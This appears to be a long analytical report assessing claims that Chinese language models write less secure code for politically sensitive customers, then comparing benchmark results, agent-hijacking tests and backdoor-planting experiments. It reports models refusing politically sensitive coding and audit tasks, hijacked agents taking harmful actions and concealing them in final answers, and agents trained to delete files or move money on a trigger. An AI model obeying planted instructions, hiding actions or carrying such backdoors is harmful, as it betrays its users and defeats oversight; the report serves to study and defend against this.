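Gerson Kroiz and Aditya Singh tried to reproduce the result as part of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and Kroiz described the attempt in *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*. They used two of CrowdStrike's triggers and a control, with 20 tasks and five answers to each. An LLM judge again scored the code from 1 to 5. Kroiz and Singh saw no noticeable difference between the triggers and the control.

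They then replaced the general score with a yes-or-no question specific to each task, such as whether the code allowed SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into an ordinary text field. They also tested whether the triggers made R1 worse at programming in general, and ran 282 tasks from CyberSecEval 4, a test set that checks code with fixed rules instead of an LLM judge. None of these tests showed a noticeable difference either.

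The null result is weaker than it looks because the tests could have missed a real difference. If R1's true rates were 19% and 27.2%, a test with 100 answers on each side would find a significant difference only about 28% of the time, and one with 282 on each side about 64% of the time. Kroiz also warns that CrowdStrike left out many details of its design, and that neither he nor Singh has a background in security.

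The baselines are harder to reconcile. With no trigger, R1 wrote vulnerable code about 85% of the time in Kroiz's version of the test, compared with 19% in CrowdStrike's, so a trigger could not have raised Kroiz's rate much. A commenter who read a set of Kroiz's answers agreed that the code was insecure. Many of the tasks were simple requests with a safe and an unsafe solution, such as showing a visitor's search term on a web page, and Kroiz counted any score of 3 or more as vulnerable. CrowdStrike doesn't give its cut-off. The gap between the baselines suggests that the choice of tasks and scoring affects the results far more than any trigger either team tested.

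No independent team appears to have reproduced CrowdStrike's result on R1 since.

### Five models and a federal agency

Booz Allen Hamilton's May 2026 test, *What's in America's Code?*, compares four Chinese models with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The main chart shows how each model's vulnerability score changed when a request for an internal administration console came from a US government agency instead of an unnamed user. A separate chart gives the share of politically sensitive tasks that each model refused.

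| Model | Change in vulnerability score for a US agency | Sensitive tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | +130% | 54% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +20% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | +5% | 8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −18% | 2% |

Booz Allen concludes that three of the four Chinese models write more vulnerable code when the code is for the US government. Kimi was the exception, and Help Net Security notes that it had the lowest overall vulnerability score of the five models, below Claude's. These results are hard to explain by country of origin alone.

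According to its technical appendix, Booz Allen scored only 1,016 of its 3,389 test runs (30%) for vulnerabilities, a much smaller sample than the headline total. It says the rest went unscored because models refused the tasks, but refusals can hardly be the whole reason, because only MiniMax refused at least 70% of even the sensitive tasks. Some runs, such as audits of existing code, probably produced no new program to score.

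Those 1,016 programs are spread over five models, several tasks and as many as 27 triggers. Booz Allen repeated each test up to 15 times, so the comparison for one model on the administration console may rest on about 15 programs under each prompt. It publishes no confidence intervals. To see what 15 programs could show, suppose that each contains two flaws on average and that flaws occur independently. Under the plain prompt there would then be about 30 flaws in all. An increase of 130% would bring the total to 69, and z would be:

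(69 − 30) / √(69 + 30) ≈ 3.9

Chance would rarely produce that. For MiniMax, the same calculation compares 36 flaws with 30 and gives a z of only 0.7. An increase of 5%, as for DeepSeek, would need nearly 1,600 programs under each prompt to reach 1.96, the threshold for a single test. That is more programs than the whole study scored. On these assumptions, the evidence supports an effect in one Chinese model, not three. (Flaws within a program tend to share a cause, so even 3.9 is probably too high.)

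According to a webinar transcript in Booz Allen's *There are major risks with allowing Chinese LLMs to code*, the company's software also extends a test beyond its planned size when early results hint at an effect. This is a sensible way to find leads, but if the final figure includes the early runs that prompted the extension, it will tend to exaggerate the effect. A fresh set of runs would avoid that, and the company does not say whether it made one.

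### What changed besides the customer

It is unclear which prompt produced Booz Allen's main chart. The chart's example is a single line, "for a U.S. government agency", but according to the appendix, the tests in which models wrote, audited or modified code used longer personas instead. The neutral persona is a senior software engineer with no further background. The American persona works for a defence contractor, must meet federal cybersecurity standards, and takes pride in "hardened, production-grade code".

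If the chart used these personas, the American prompt differed in both nationality and security instructions. Claude may then have written safer code because of those instructions. Qwen's result would be more worrying, since its code would have become worse despite the same instructions.

The Chinese persona in the appendix is an engineer at a Chinese telecoms company. Booz Allen also wrote a nearly identical persona for an American telecoms company, with American security standards in place of the Chinese ones. Comparing these two would have been better, but Booz Allen does not publish that result.

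The chart shows a score, while the text reports "130% more security vulnerabilities", and neither explains how the score combines flaws of different severity. The appendix elsewhere refers to vulnerability density, which normally means flaws per line of code. In the webinar, Booz Allen's Justin Page said that Claude wrote a lot more code for the federal agency. If the score is a density, the extra code could account for Claude's improvement. For example, five flaws in 500 lines is a density of 10 per thousand lines, while the same five flaws in 610 lines is 8.2 per thousand, or 18% lower.

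The report calls the flaws "highly obfuscated" and says that ordinary scanners missed them. Yet a company source told Fox News that the flaws included hardcoded passwords, SQL injection and outdated encryption, which are among the most familiar problems such scanners look for. The company also used static analysis, which inspects code automatically without running it, as one of its scoring methods. Some of the flaws may well have been subtle, but the published material includes no examples that would let a reader judge.

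The report mentions both cloud services and local copies, but a company representative contradicted this, telling Fox News that the team used the Chinese models only online. A host can add its own instructions or filters, so a change seen only through an online service might not come from the weights. CrowdStrike avoided this problem by running the downloaded model.

Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, told Fox News that the prompts were unnatural because a government developer would be unlikely to name an employer such as the FBI. Booz Allen replied in the webinar that less experienced developers do mention their customers, especially at start-ups with government contracts. Lennart Heim, an independent AI researcher, said that an agent can also find the customer's name in the files it reads, for example in a licence notice. Agents therefore encounter the cue more often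 than they would through prompts alone, though a licence notice may not have the same effect as a direct statement.

### Tasks the models refused

The evidence that politics affects coding is much stronger for refusals. In CrowdStrike's test, R1 refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, while Western models almost always complied. If that rate comes from 250 answers, its margin of error is about six percentage points, so chance is very unlikely to explain the gap. R1 often planned the program in detail, sometimes after noting that Falun Gong was a sensitive group, and then replied only that it could not help.

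Booz Allen tested refusals with 20 prompts about work for the US government. Most came in pairs, one directed against China and one against Russia. For example, a model might have to build a tool that detects Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group, or one that detects Cozy Bear, a Russian group. If a model accepts the Cozy Bear task but refuses the Volt Typhoon one, the refusal is evidently not due to government security work in general.

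Booz Allen claims that every Chinese model complied with the Russian version of every prompt and refused the Chinese version, and that the pattern held "across all five vendors". The fifth vendor is Anthropic, whose model refused 2% of the tasks. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused 8%, which is hard to reconcile with refusing every prompt about China. In the webinar, the wording became "every time or almost every time".

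The study also has 11 prompts about China but only nine about Russia. The two tasks with no Russian counterpart are an app for Uyghurs abroad and an app for whistleblowers, so the study can't show whether a model would have helped with similar requests about Russia. A whistleblower platform is also the example Booz Allen prints above its chart of refusal rates.

The models' stated reasons were not always about China. One MiniMax response quoted by Booz Allen cited a rule against helping with any military system and included reasoning about whether to refuse, but still provided the code. DeepSeek V4-Pro, however, refused to build a website for a Falun Gong organisation, citing China's ban on the group. In that case, Chinese content rules affected an ordinary programming job, regardless of who the developer was.

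A refusal to write code is more an inconvenience than a hidden danger, because the developer can see that no code has arrived and can switch models. A refused security audit is more serious if nobody follows it up. Booz Allen reports that MiniMax consistently refused to audit code for a US weapons system. If an automated process recorded no findings after such a refusal, existing flaws could go undetected, although the refusal would not add new ones.

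### Editing the weights of Qwen3-Coder

Hirundo, an Israeli company that modifies AI models, tested a 30-billion-weight version of Qwen3-Coder (Luria, 2026, *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries. We Fixed It*). The model had to build a web service in which users sign up, log in and store a secret. The task came from BaxBench, a public benchmark that runs each program and attacks it with ready-made exploits. Hirundo counted a program as hackable only if an attack succeeded, which is stricter than having an LLM judge decide whether a suspicious line is dangerous.

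Hirundo's team requested 190 apps for each of three customers: a US defence contractor, a Chinese defence contractor and a Hong Kong democracy group. It requested another 380 using two neutral prompts, one with no customer and one for a football fan club. Only the customer changed, so the comparison isolates the customer's effect much better than Booz Allen's personas did. But all the apps came from one task, so the study can't show whether the effect extends to payment systems or industrial software.

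According to Luria, the American contractor's apps were 19% more likely to be hackable than the Chinese contractor's. The Russian news report *ИИ-модель Alibaba создавала уязвимый код для США чаще, чем для Китая* (2026) gives the rates as 70% and 59%. With 190 apps for each contractor, the difference has a z-score of about 2.2, almost the same as in the Tibet example.

Luria reports two other gaps. Apps for the Hong Kong group were 28% more likely to let any user read everyone else's secrets. In a smaller test, with 70 apps per prompt, the prompt also asked for secure code, and the American contractor's apps were 27% more likely to be hackable than a neutral customer's. The three headline results use different combinations of customer, measure and instructions, and many other combinations were possible. Correcting for even three tests would raise the threshold for significance to a z of about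 2.4, slightly above the main result's z.

If a model writes worse code for American customers than for Chinese ones, the gap doesn't show whether the word "American" made the code worse or the word "Chinese" made it better.

Hirundo then edited the model's weights to remove its alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, which it calls Westernization, and repeated the tests. All three gaps disappeared. Luria presents this as the first proof that the vulnerability is in the weights and that removing the political alignment fixes it. Hirundo's tests before the edit had already shown that the vulnerability is in the weights, because Hirundo, like CrowdStrike, ran the model directly and changed only the prompt.

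The claim about political alignment is new, but the sample is too small to establish it. The original model had a gap of 11 points, with a standard error of about 5. If the edited model had no gap and a similar standard error, the change would have a standard error of about 7, giving a z of only about 1.6. A gap that was partly due to chance would also tend to shrink in a second test, whatever Hirundo had done to the weights.

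Hirundo compared the original model with one edited version, so its test does not rule out that any edit of similar size would have had the same effect. As a control, the team could remove something unrelated to politics, such as the model's knowledge of cooking, and check whether the gap remains.

Luria also describes the earlier CrowdStrike and Booz Allen results as "early evidence of backdoors", a much stronger claim than either company made. CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained R1 to write insecure code, and Booz Allen said it had no proof of intent.

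### Extra flaws per thousand programs

Relative increases sound larger than the same results in absolute terms, and they don't show how often the code was flawed to begin with. Two of the studies include enough information to convert the relative increases to absolute ones.

| Comparison | Flawed outputs per 1,000 without the cue | With the cue | Extra |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike: no customer, then a control system in Tibet | 190 | 272 | 82 |
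| Luria: Chinese contractor, then US contractor | 590 | 700 | 110 |

Booz Allen's 130% increase cannot be similarly converted into a number of added flaws, because the company does not publish a rate of flawed programs. The increase would add 26 flaws per 1,000 programs if Qwen3-Coder had produced 20 for an unnamed user, but 520 if it had produced 400.

The extra flaws are a minority of the total in both rows of the table. In the earlier example of 100,000 functions with the cue in one prompt out of five, CrowdStrike's rates would mean about 66 extra usable flaws on top of the roughly 760 the model produces anyway. A company that switched models only to avoid the politically triggered flaws would be ignoring most of its problem. If every prompt contained the cue, the extra flaws would rise to about 330, a good reason to consider a different model.

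All three firms that report an effect sell something to people who worry about it. CrowdStrike sells security software and services. Booz Allen tests AI models, works for the US government, and wants Chinese models banned from government and critical infrastructure work. Hirundo offers a service that it says fixes the problem, and has released its edited version of Qwen3-Coder. These interests don't make the results false, but they give each firm a reason to publish positive findings and withhold null ones, so the missing rates and intervals matter. None of the four Chinese model makers responded when Fox News asked about Booz Allen's report, and Alibaba did not respond to questions about political bias in Qwen for CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find*.

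### Why a customer's name might change the code

CrowdStrike's preferred explanation draws on emergent misalignment, in which narrow training has broad and unwanted effects. Jan Betley and colleagues described it in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code written without any warning to the user. The model then gave hostile or harmful answers to unrelated questions, such as recommending that AI enslave humanity. This did not happen when the training examples made clear that the insecure code was for a security class.

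Later experiments reproduced the effect with other material, such as bad medical advice, and in much smaller models. Researchers at OpenAI found that a few hundred good examples could largely reverse it. The effect is well supported, but Betley's team found that training a model on bad code gave it bad attitudes, while CrowdStrike suggests the reverse happened in R1. Political training may have taught R1 to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something negative, and those associations may then have made its code worse. This explanation is plausible, but CrowdStrike has not tested it.

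Censorship training could also worsen code more directly. In Booz Allen's webinar, Page said that some models responded to a simple request from a federal agency with up to 150 lines of reasoning about what Chinese policy allowed, and then wrote worse code. If a model's reasoning is mostly about whether it may help, it could easily handle passwords less carefully. This mechanism can't be confirmed for Qwen3-Coder, which showed by far the largest effect, because its reasoning was only partly available.

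Two papers provide independent evidence that political behaviour is built into these models. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) traces geopolitical bias to post-training, when developers teach a model how to respond to users. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identifies a pattern of internal activity associated with Chinese government positions in both DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3. The paper tests this by strengthening or weakening the pattern and scoring the answers to 30 questions on subjects such as Tiananmen Square and Taiwan.

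This behaviour is also fairly easy to remove. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes versions of R1 that outside groups altered to answer suppressed questions while keeping most of their general ability. According to Cybernews' *Americans re-educated Alibaba’s AI to say things China usually censors*, the American laboratory Nous Research retrained a Qwen model on about 53 million tokens and reported that the share of answers containing propaganda fell from 22% to 1%. These results concern political answers, so they don't show that censorship training causes insecure code, though the altered models make that easier to test.

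Booz Allen's figures offer little support for a simple link between refusals and bad code. If the training that produces refusals also produced bad code, the code from the models that refused most should have worsened most. MiniMax refused 80% of the sensitive tasks and its score rose by only 20%, while Kimi refused 32% and its score did not change. Four models are too few to rule out a link, especially since the refusal and coding tests used different prompts.

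Ordinary prompt wording could also explain a gap in security between personas. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) notes that more detailed security requirements can change how secure the result is, and that a bare request for secure code helps only sometimes. In a study of American models described in Express Computer's *AI writes working code 90% of the time*, a reminder to follow best practices raised the share of working, secure solutions by one to eight percentage points. The top of that range is about the size of CrowdStrike's 8.2-point difference. A persona that also describes the customer's security standards could therefore produce a gap even if politics had no effect.

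Chance can easily produce similar numbers, as a test of a Western model shows. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) varied the demographic description of the user and scanned code from OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B for security issues. The scans found 48 issues with the neutral prompt and between 34 and 71 with the other personas. The highest count is 48% above the neutral one, a larger relative increase than CrowdStrike found for Tibet. If each persona produced a similar amount of code, the difference has a z-score of about 2.1. The researchers saw no systematic pattern, which is a reasonable reading of one high count among many personas.

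Deliberate sabotage fits the published results less well than any of these. The flaws CrowdStrike describes vary from one answer to another, which is more typical of a side effect, and one of its examples for a Tibetan bank was not valid PHP, the language R1 was supposed to use. A saboteur would also be unlikely to draw attention to the trigger by refusing nearly half the requests from one group. Heim told Fox News he found it "pretty implausible" that the developers had planted these triggers on purpose. He thought the effect was probably a by-product of political fine-tuning, and not very large in practice.

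A fairly small experiment could rule out chance. If the true rates are 19% and 27.2%, about 550 answers to each of two prompts would be enough to detect the difference nine times out of ten, as long as the researchers chose the comparison beforehand. CrowdStrike collected far more, 30,250 answers for each model it tested. To separate the effect of politics from that of wording, the two prompts should differ only in the customer's nationality, as Booz Allen's telecoms personas nearly do. Researchers could test the effect of censorship training more directly by using the internal feature in R1 and Qwen3. They could keep the prompt fixed, turn the feature up and down, and count successful attacks on the resulting programs.

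## Benchmark comparisons of Chinese and Western models

The persona experiments measured how much a customer's identity changes a model's code. Researchers use security benchmarks to measure how often Chinese models write vulnerable code when the prompt gives no hint of politics or nationality, and whether Western models do better on the same tasks. These benchmarks are fixed sets of programming tasks with a standard scoring method.

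### How a benchmark scores security

A typical task is to write routine code that has a known security pitfall, such as a function that saves an uploaded file. The prompt doesn't mention the pitfall, which in this example is path traversal. Functional tests run the program to check whether it works. Testers then check its security by either scanning the code for dangerous patterns (static analysis) or attacking the running program with exploits.

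Static analysis is inexpensive and easy to repeat. *WildCode Revisited* (Khanmohammadi, Roy et al., 2025) lists earlier studies of AI-written code and reports that most relied mainly on static analysis. For example, *LLM-CSEC* (Shahid, Ahmed and Ranjan, 2025) tested ten models, none of them Chinese, with 84 prompts for C and C++ programs. The prompts were based on known types of flaw, and three static analysis tools checked the resulting code.

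These tools make mistakes in both directions. Suppose a model writes four versions of the upload function:

| Program | Functional test | Static tool | Exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the file name unchecked | Passes | Warning | Succeeds |
| Checks the name in a way the tool doesn't recognise | Passes | Warning | Fails |
| Checks the name, but leaves a gap | Passes | No warning | Succeeds |
| Never saves the file | Fails | No warning | Fails |

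The static tool flags two of the four programs, or 50%. Exploits succeed against two of the three that work, or 67%. Only one of the four both works and is secure. All three figures are correct, but they measure different things, and the program that does nothing looks safe under static analysis. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) makes the same point about benchmarks that never check whether the code works.

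Newer benchmarks test both whether code works and whether it is secure. SeCodePLT classifies answers as failing, working but insecure, or working and secure. BaxBench, which supplied Hirundo's task, tests models on writing complete web services and runs exploits only against the services that pass its functional tests. The exploits succeed against about half of these.

Vulnerability rates from different studies are hard to compare. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* cites a study that found at least 62% of 331,000 C programs vulnerable, and another that found exploitable flaws in at least 11% of 2,500 PHP websites. The C study used formal verification, which tries to prove mathematically whether a program can fail in certain ways, and found only minor differences between the nine models it covered. The gap between 62% and 11% probably reflects the languages and methods more than the models.

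### Four models on the same 75 tasks

*Usability as a Weapon* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares four models on the same 75 Python tasks, drawn from two general benchmarks of secure coding, with three tasks for each of 25 types of flaw. It counts the programs that passed both functional and security tests. All four models date from November or December 2025.

| Model | Working and secure | Share |
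|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash (Google) | 55 of 75 | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 54 of 75 | 72% |
| GPT-5.1 (OpenAI) | 49 of 75 | 65% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37 of 75 | 49% |

Chance is an unlikely explanation for DeepSeek's lower score. All four models succeeded on the same 33 tasks, and DeepSeek succeeded on only 37, so it can have beaten any one of the others on at most four. In a comparison with GPT-5.1, the closest of the three, only the tasks that one model solved and the other did not matter. The split most favourable to DeepSeek is 16 to 4, which gives:

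z = (16 − 4) / √(16 + 4) ≈ 2.7

That is above the 2.4 needed after correcting for three comparisons. The gap could also matter in practice. If all of the 24-point difference from Gemini were insecure code, DeepSeek would write 240 more insecure programs per thousand than Gemini. That is about three times the effect CrowdStrike reported when prompts mentioned Tibet, and it would occur without any such cue.

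But the score counts both insecure and broken programs as failures, and Li and colleagues do not report how many there were of each. If only 51 of DeepSeek's programs worked, then 37 of those 51, or 73%, were secure, which is the share Gemini would have if all of its programs worked. Broken code is much less dangerous than a working program with a hidden flaw, because a developer usually notices that the code is broken and asks for a new version.

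Programming language made nearly as much difference as the choice of model. Gemini 3 Flash, the best of the four in Python, fell to 65% in JavaScript and 52% in C. Li and colleagues also tested an attack that works through the wording of feature requests. Success rates for each of its three variants differed by less than seven percentage points across the models, and DeepSeek's was never the highest.

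### Country and capability

The four models were released around the same time but probably differ in ability. In April 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, tested the later DeepSeek V4 Pro and found that it performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. It was the most capable Chinese model CAISI said it had evaluated. DeepSeek-V3.2 was therefore probably weaker than the Western models in the table, and a weaker model from any country would be expected to produce fewer programs that pass both kinds of test.

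A fairer test would match models by ability. CAISI estimates ability on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini scored 749, with overlapping margins of error, while GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Comparing V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini on BaxBench would come much closer to isolating the effect of country of origin. CAISI compared the two on capability and cost, but not on secure coding.

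Matching models by size has its own problems, because some Western models are built on Chinese ones. For *The Language of Security*, Cicalese, Della Porta and colleagues (2026) generated 40,230 programs with three open-weight models of moderate size: Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Athene-V2. The American company Nexusflow made Athene-V2 by training Qwen 2.5 further, so two of the three share a Chinese origin. The study's main finding was that removing a single phrase from a prompt, such as one that states a condition, could make insecure code more likely.

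Other results also don't fit a simple ranking by country. In Booz Allen's test, Kimi K2.5 had a lower overall vulnerability score than Claude Opus 4.6. Coding agents in general perform poorly on larger tasks. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reports that most of the working solutions from agents on the SusVibes benchmark were insecure, even when the request included a hint about the vulnerability. On a similar benchmark, SecureVibeBench, even the best agent produced few solutions that were both correct and secure.

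The public results neither show nor rule out that a model's country of origin predicts how secure its code is among equally capable models. DeepSeek's low score is a good reason to test DeepSeek carefully, but it is weak evidence about Qwen, Kimi or GLM, which different companies trained on different data.

### How an outsider can take over a coding agent

Besides writing insecure code unprompted, a coding agent can write code that an attacker wants. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes agent hijacking, also known as indirect prompt injection, as an attack in which someone places malicious instructions in data that an agent is likely to read.

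Suppose a developer asks her agent to fix a bug that a stranger reported on the project's public page. The agent reads the report, several files and perhaps a package's documentation. All this text goes into the same prompt as the developer's request, and the model has no fully reliable way to tell her instructions from text meant only as information. If the stranger's report contains an instruction, the model may follow it.

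The result depends on what the agent is allowed to do. If it can edit files, it might remove a security check or add a dependency that the stranger controls. If it can run commands, it might send out the company's password for publishing new versions. It may then report, perhaps truthfully, that it has fixed the bug, leaving the developer to find the other change herself.

An attacker can hijack an agent without access to the model's weights, its training data or the server that runs it. The model's maker need not be involved, and comparing the weights with the original would not reveal the attack. Chinese intelligence could hijack an agent that runs on Claude, and a criminal in Ohio could hijack one that runs on Kimi. If a Chinese model is easier to hijack, the company using it is more exposed to every attacker, most of whom have no connection with the model's maker.

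Results also depend on the coding agent that runs the model. *NameTrap* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave files that an attacker had altered to six coding agents, all running the same Qwen model. The agents wrote the flaw the attacker intended in 22.5% to 56.0% of attempts, depending on the agent.

### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

In September 2025, CAISI published its first comparison of how vulnerable Chinese and American models are to hijacking. It tested three DeepSeek models against OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and open-weight gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely than those running on US frontier models to follow malicious instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing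 emails, ran malware and gave away login details. CAISI ran the downloaded weights itself, as TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* notes, so DeepSeek's servers did not affect the results.

This is a large gap, but NIST's summary gives only the ratio. A twelvefold difference could mean 12% against 1%, or 60% against 5%. The models also differed in ability. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real bugs from public projects, R1-0528 solved 45% of the tasks, compared with 63% for GPT-5 and 67% for Opus 4. The natural comparison is with gpt-oss, an American open-weight model that solved 43%, but the summary doesn't give its hijacking rate separately.

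The announcement was also openly political, with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". Its political tone is a reason to want the full figures, though CAISI has since published a more favourable result for a Chinese model.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, tested whether hidden instructions could hijack the model in a simulated office, where it used tools to handle invented emails, calendar entries and documents. The testers combined four malicious goals with three places to hide an instruction. For each model and combination, they used one set of scenarios to find the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks, then measured its success on another set. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

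A model that resists every known attack may still be vulnerable to new ones, because its developer can train it to recognise the known ones. CAISI had concluded in an earlier account of its hijacking experiments that tests need to adapt to the system under attack, so it also used an automated system that kept devising new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more rounds of these attacks than the other open-weight models CAISI tested, but fewer than the closed American ones. This test covered only one malicious goal and one hiding place for the attack, with five runs.

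The American models also had an advantage because CAISI tested them with their providers' extra safeguards switched on and ran the Chinese models without any extra safeguards. The comparison is realistic for a company choosing between a commercial service and weights it will run itself, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the weights. The scenarios came from office work, so the result may not carry over to an agent that reads code.

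CAISI's December 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking measured capability and censorship but not hijacking. CAISI found that the model agreed with about 26% of a set of Communist Party talking points when asked in Chinese and 7% when asked in English. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute later tested how well Kimi K3 could attack other systems. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, against 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. This ability is a danger to other people's systems, which is a separate issue from the security of the code K3 writes for its own users.

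### A public contest against 13 models

The broadest comparison of hijacking comes from a contest that the American security company Gray Swan ran with government institutes and several AI laboratories. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The models had random names so that participants could not single out one company's product.

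An attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and, in nearly every scenario, also hid it in its final answer. Participants succeeded against every model. The success rate was 0.5% of attempts against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, 4.8% against Kimi K2 Thinking and 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the coding scenarios, where an attacker might tell an agent to add a backdoor while fixing a bug, the rate across all models was 2.5%, about half the rate for agents using other tools.

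The participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Real attackers usually have neither advantage, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound for a single exchange. However, attackers can try many times. If attempts were independent, 100 attempts would have a 39% chance of breaking Opus 4.5 at least once and a 99% chance of breaking Kimi. The Opus figure is only a rough guide, because nobody broke Opus in 24 of its 37 scenarios.

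After the contest, the researchers collected 2,679 successful attacks and tried them on all 13 models and two others. (They left out the attacks on screen-based tasks for models that can't read images, such as Kimi.)

| Model | Maker | Weights | Attacks that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 VL 235B | Alibaba | Open | 53% |
| Nova 1 Premier | Amazon | Closed | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | Closed | 45% |
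| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | Open | 35% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot | Open | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | Closed | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | Closed | 2.5% |

These rates are much higher than the contest's because every attack in the collection had already worked at least once. Gemini 3 Pro was not included in the contest, so nobody had designed an attack for it, which may make its score look better than it should.

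A model's country of origin is a poor predictor of these results. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were the hardest to break in the contest, but the Chinese models did no worse as a group than Amazon's Nova 1 Premier or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro was easier to hijack than Kimi K2, although both score about 85% on GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific knowledge. Part of that gap comes from screen-based tasks, which Kimi did not attempt and on which Gemini did especially badly.

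General ability did not explain much either. Its correlation with attack success was weak (r = −0.31) and, with only 13 models, could easily be due to chance. Dziemian and colleagues think that the model family and how its maker trained it matter more. American companies may also have better training material, since the organisers gave each participating laboratory the attacks on its own models. All the Chinese models in the contest had open weights, so the results can't fully separate the effect of Chinese origin from that of the habits of companies that release open models.

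The ranking is also out of date. The organisers have repeated the contest several times, up to August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), and most of the models in the table now have successors. The finding that attacks transfer between models should stay relevant for longer. Attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on every other model, so replacing a Chinese model with a Western one would not remove the risk. A company can reduce the risk for any model by limiting what the agent is allowed to do after it reads outside material.

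### Rare triggers in an average score

All these benchmarks measure a model's average behavior on prompts the testers chose. A backdoor triggered by one company's name would not affect the score if that name never appeared in the tasks.

Random sampling would hardly help testers detect such a backdoor. If a model writes vulnerable code half the time, but always does so when a prompt contains a cue found in one prompt out of 10,000, the cue raises its average rate from 50% to 50.005%. Testers would need about 770 million programs from this model, and as many from an identical one without the backdoor, for that difference to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. The 75 tasks that Li and colleagues used would have less than a 1% chance of including the cue.

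A good score is also weaker evidence if the developer can prepare for the test. V4 Pro performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in DeepSeek's own benchmark results, but it only matched the older GPT-5 in CAISI's tests, some of which are not public. Public security tasks have the same problem, because a company may train on them deliberately or the answers may end up in its training data by accident.

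Agents also weaken one limit on deliberate influence. The maker of a downloaded model cannot send it new instructions directly, but agents read public files, which anyone can publish. A maker that had trained its model to obey a secret phrase could therefore choose its targets after release by placing the phrase where their agents were likely to read it. There is no evidence that any company has done this, but a hijacking contest would reveal such training only if a participant happened to type the phrase.

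## Experiments that plant hidden behaviour in a model

A benchmark can easily miss a rare backdoor, so some researchers plant one themselves. Because they know the trigger, they can measure how reliably the hidden behaviour appears and check whether ordinary tests reveal it or later training removes it. The results show what a model's maker, a later trainer or someone who tampers with training data could do.

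### How a model learns two behaviours at once

A language model's output depends on its prompt. The same weights produce Python after a Python file and Java after a Java file, because training made each kind of code likely in its own context. A backdoor relies on this dependence. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a backdoor as a conditional instruction that the model has learned, and distinguishes it from malware in a model's files, which runs when someone loads them.

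Suppose that 95% of the examples in a training set are ordinary requests followed by sound code, and the other 5% contain a trigger followed by flawed code. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average penalty:

average penalty = 0.95 × L(sound code | no trigger) + 0.05 × L(flawed code | trigger)

L is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the code in the example, so it is zero when that probability is 1. Suppose the model can write only a sound version or a flawed one. If it ignores the trigger, its lowest possible average L is about 0.2, which it reaches by writing flawed code 5% of the time whatever the prompt. If it uses the trigger, it can bring both terms close to zero. Training therefore pushes the weights towards recognising the trigger, without anyone writing a rule for it, while the ordinary examples keep the rest of the model's code sound.

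Tests that don't include the trigger measure only how a model behaves without it. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in agents that were built on Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and used tools to handle files, email and bank accounts. When the trigger was present, the agents took the harmful action, such as deleting a file or transferring money, nearly 100% of the time. Without it, they almost never did. The best backdoored agents did ordinary tasks about as well as the original model. The original completed only 50% to 69% of those tasks, so a slight decline would have been hard to notice.

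Six of Huang's altered models were much easier to detect. They obeyed the trigger every time but could complete no more than 8% of their ordinary tasks, so anyone who tried them would have known something was wrong. A blog post about the paper, *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics* (2026), also summarises *Sleeper Cell*, a March 2026 study by Pallakonda and colleagues. Their model misbehaved in 99.6% of tests once the date reached 2026, and in 0.7% of tests on other dates. At the lower rate, a hundred ordinary tests would have about an even chance of exposing the behaviour at least once, but the testers would also have to recognise it. An unrequested bank transfer would be obvious, but a missing security check in one program out of 140 would look like an ordinary error.

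### Early experiments on code

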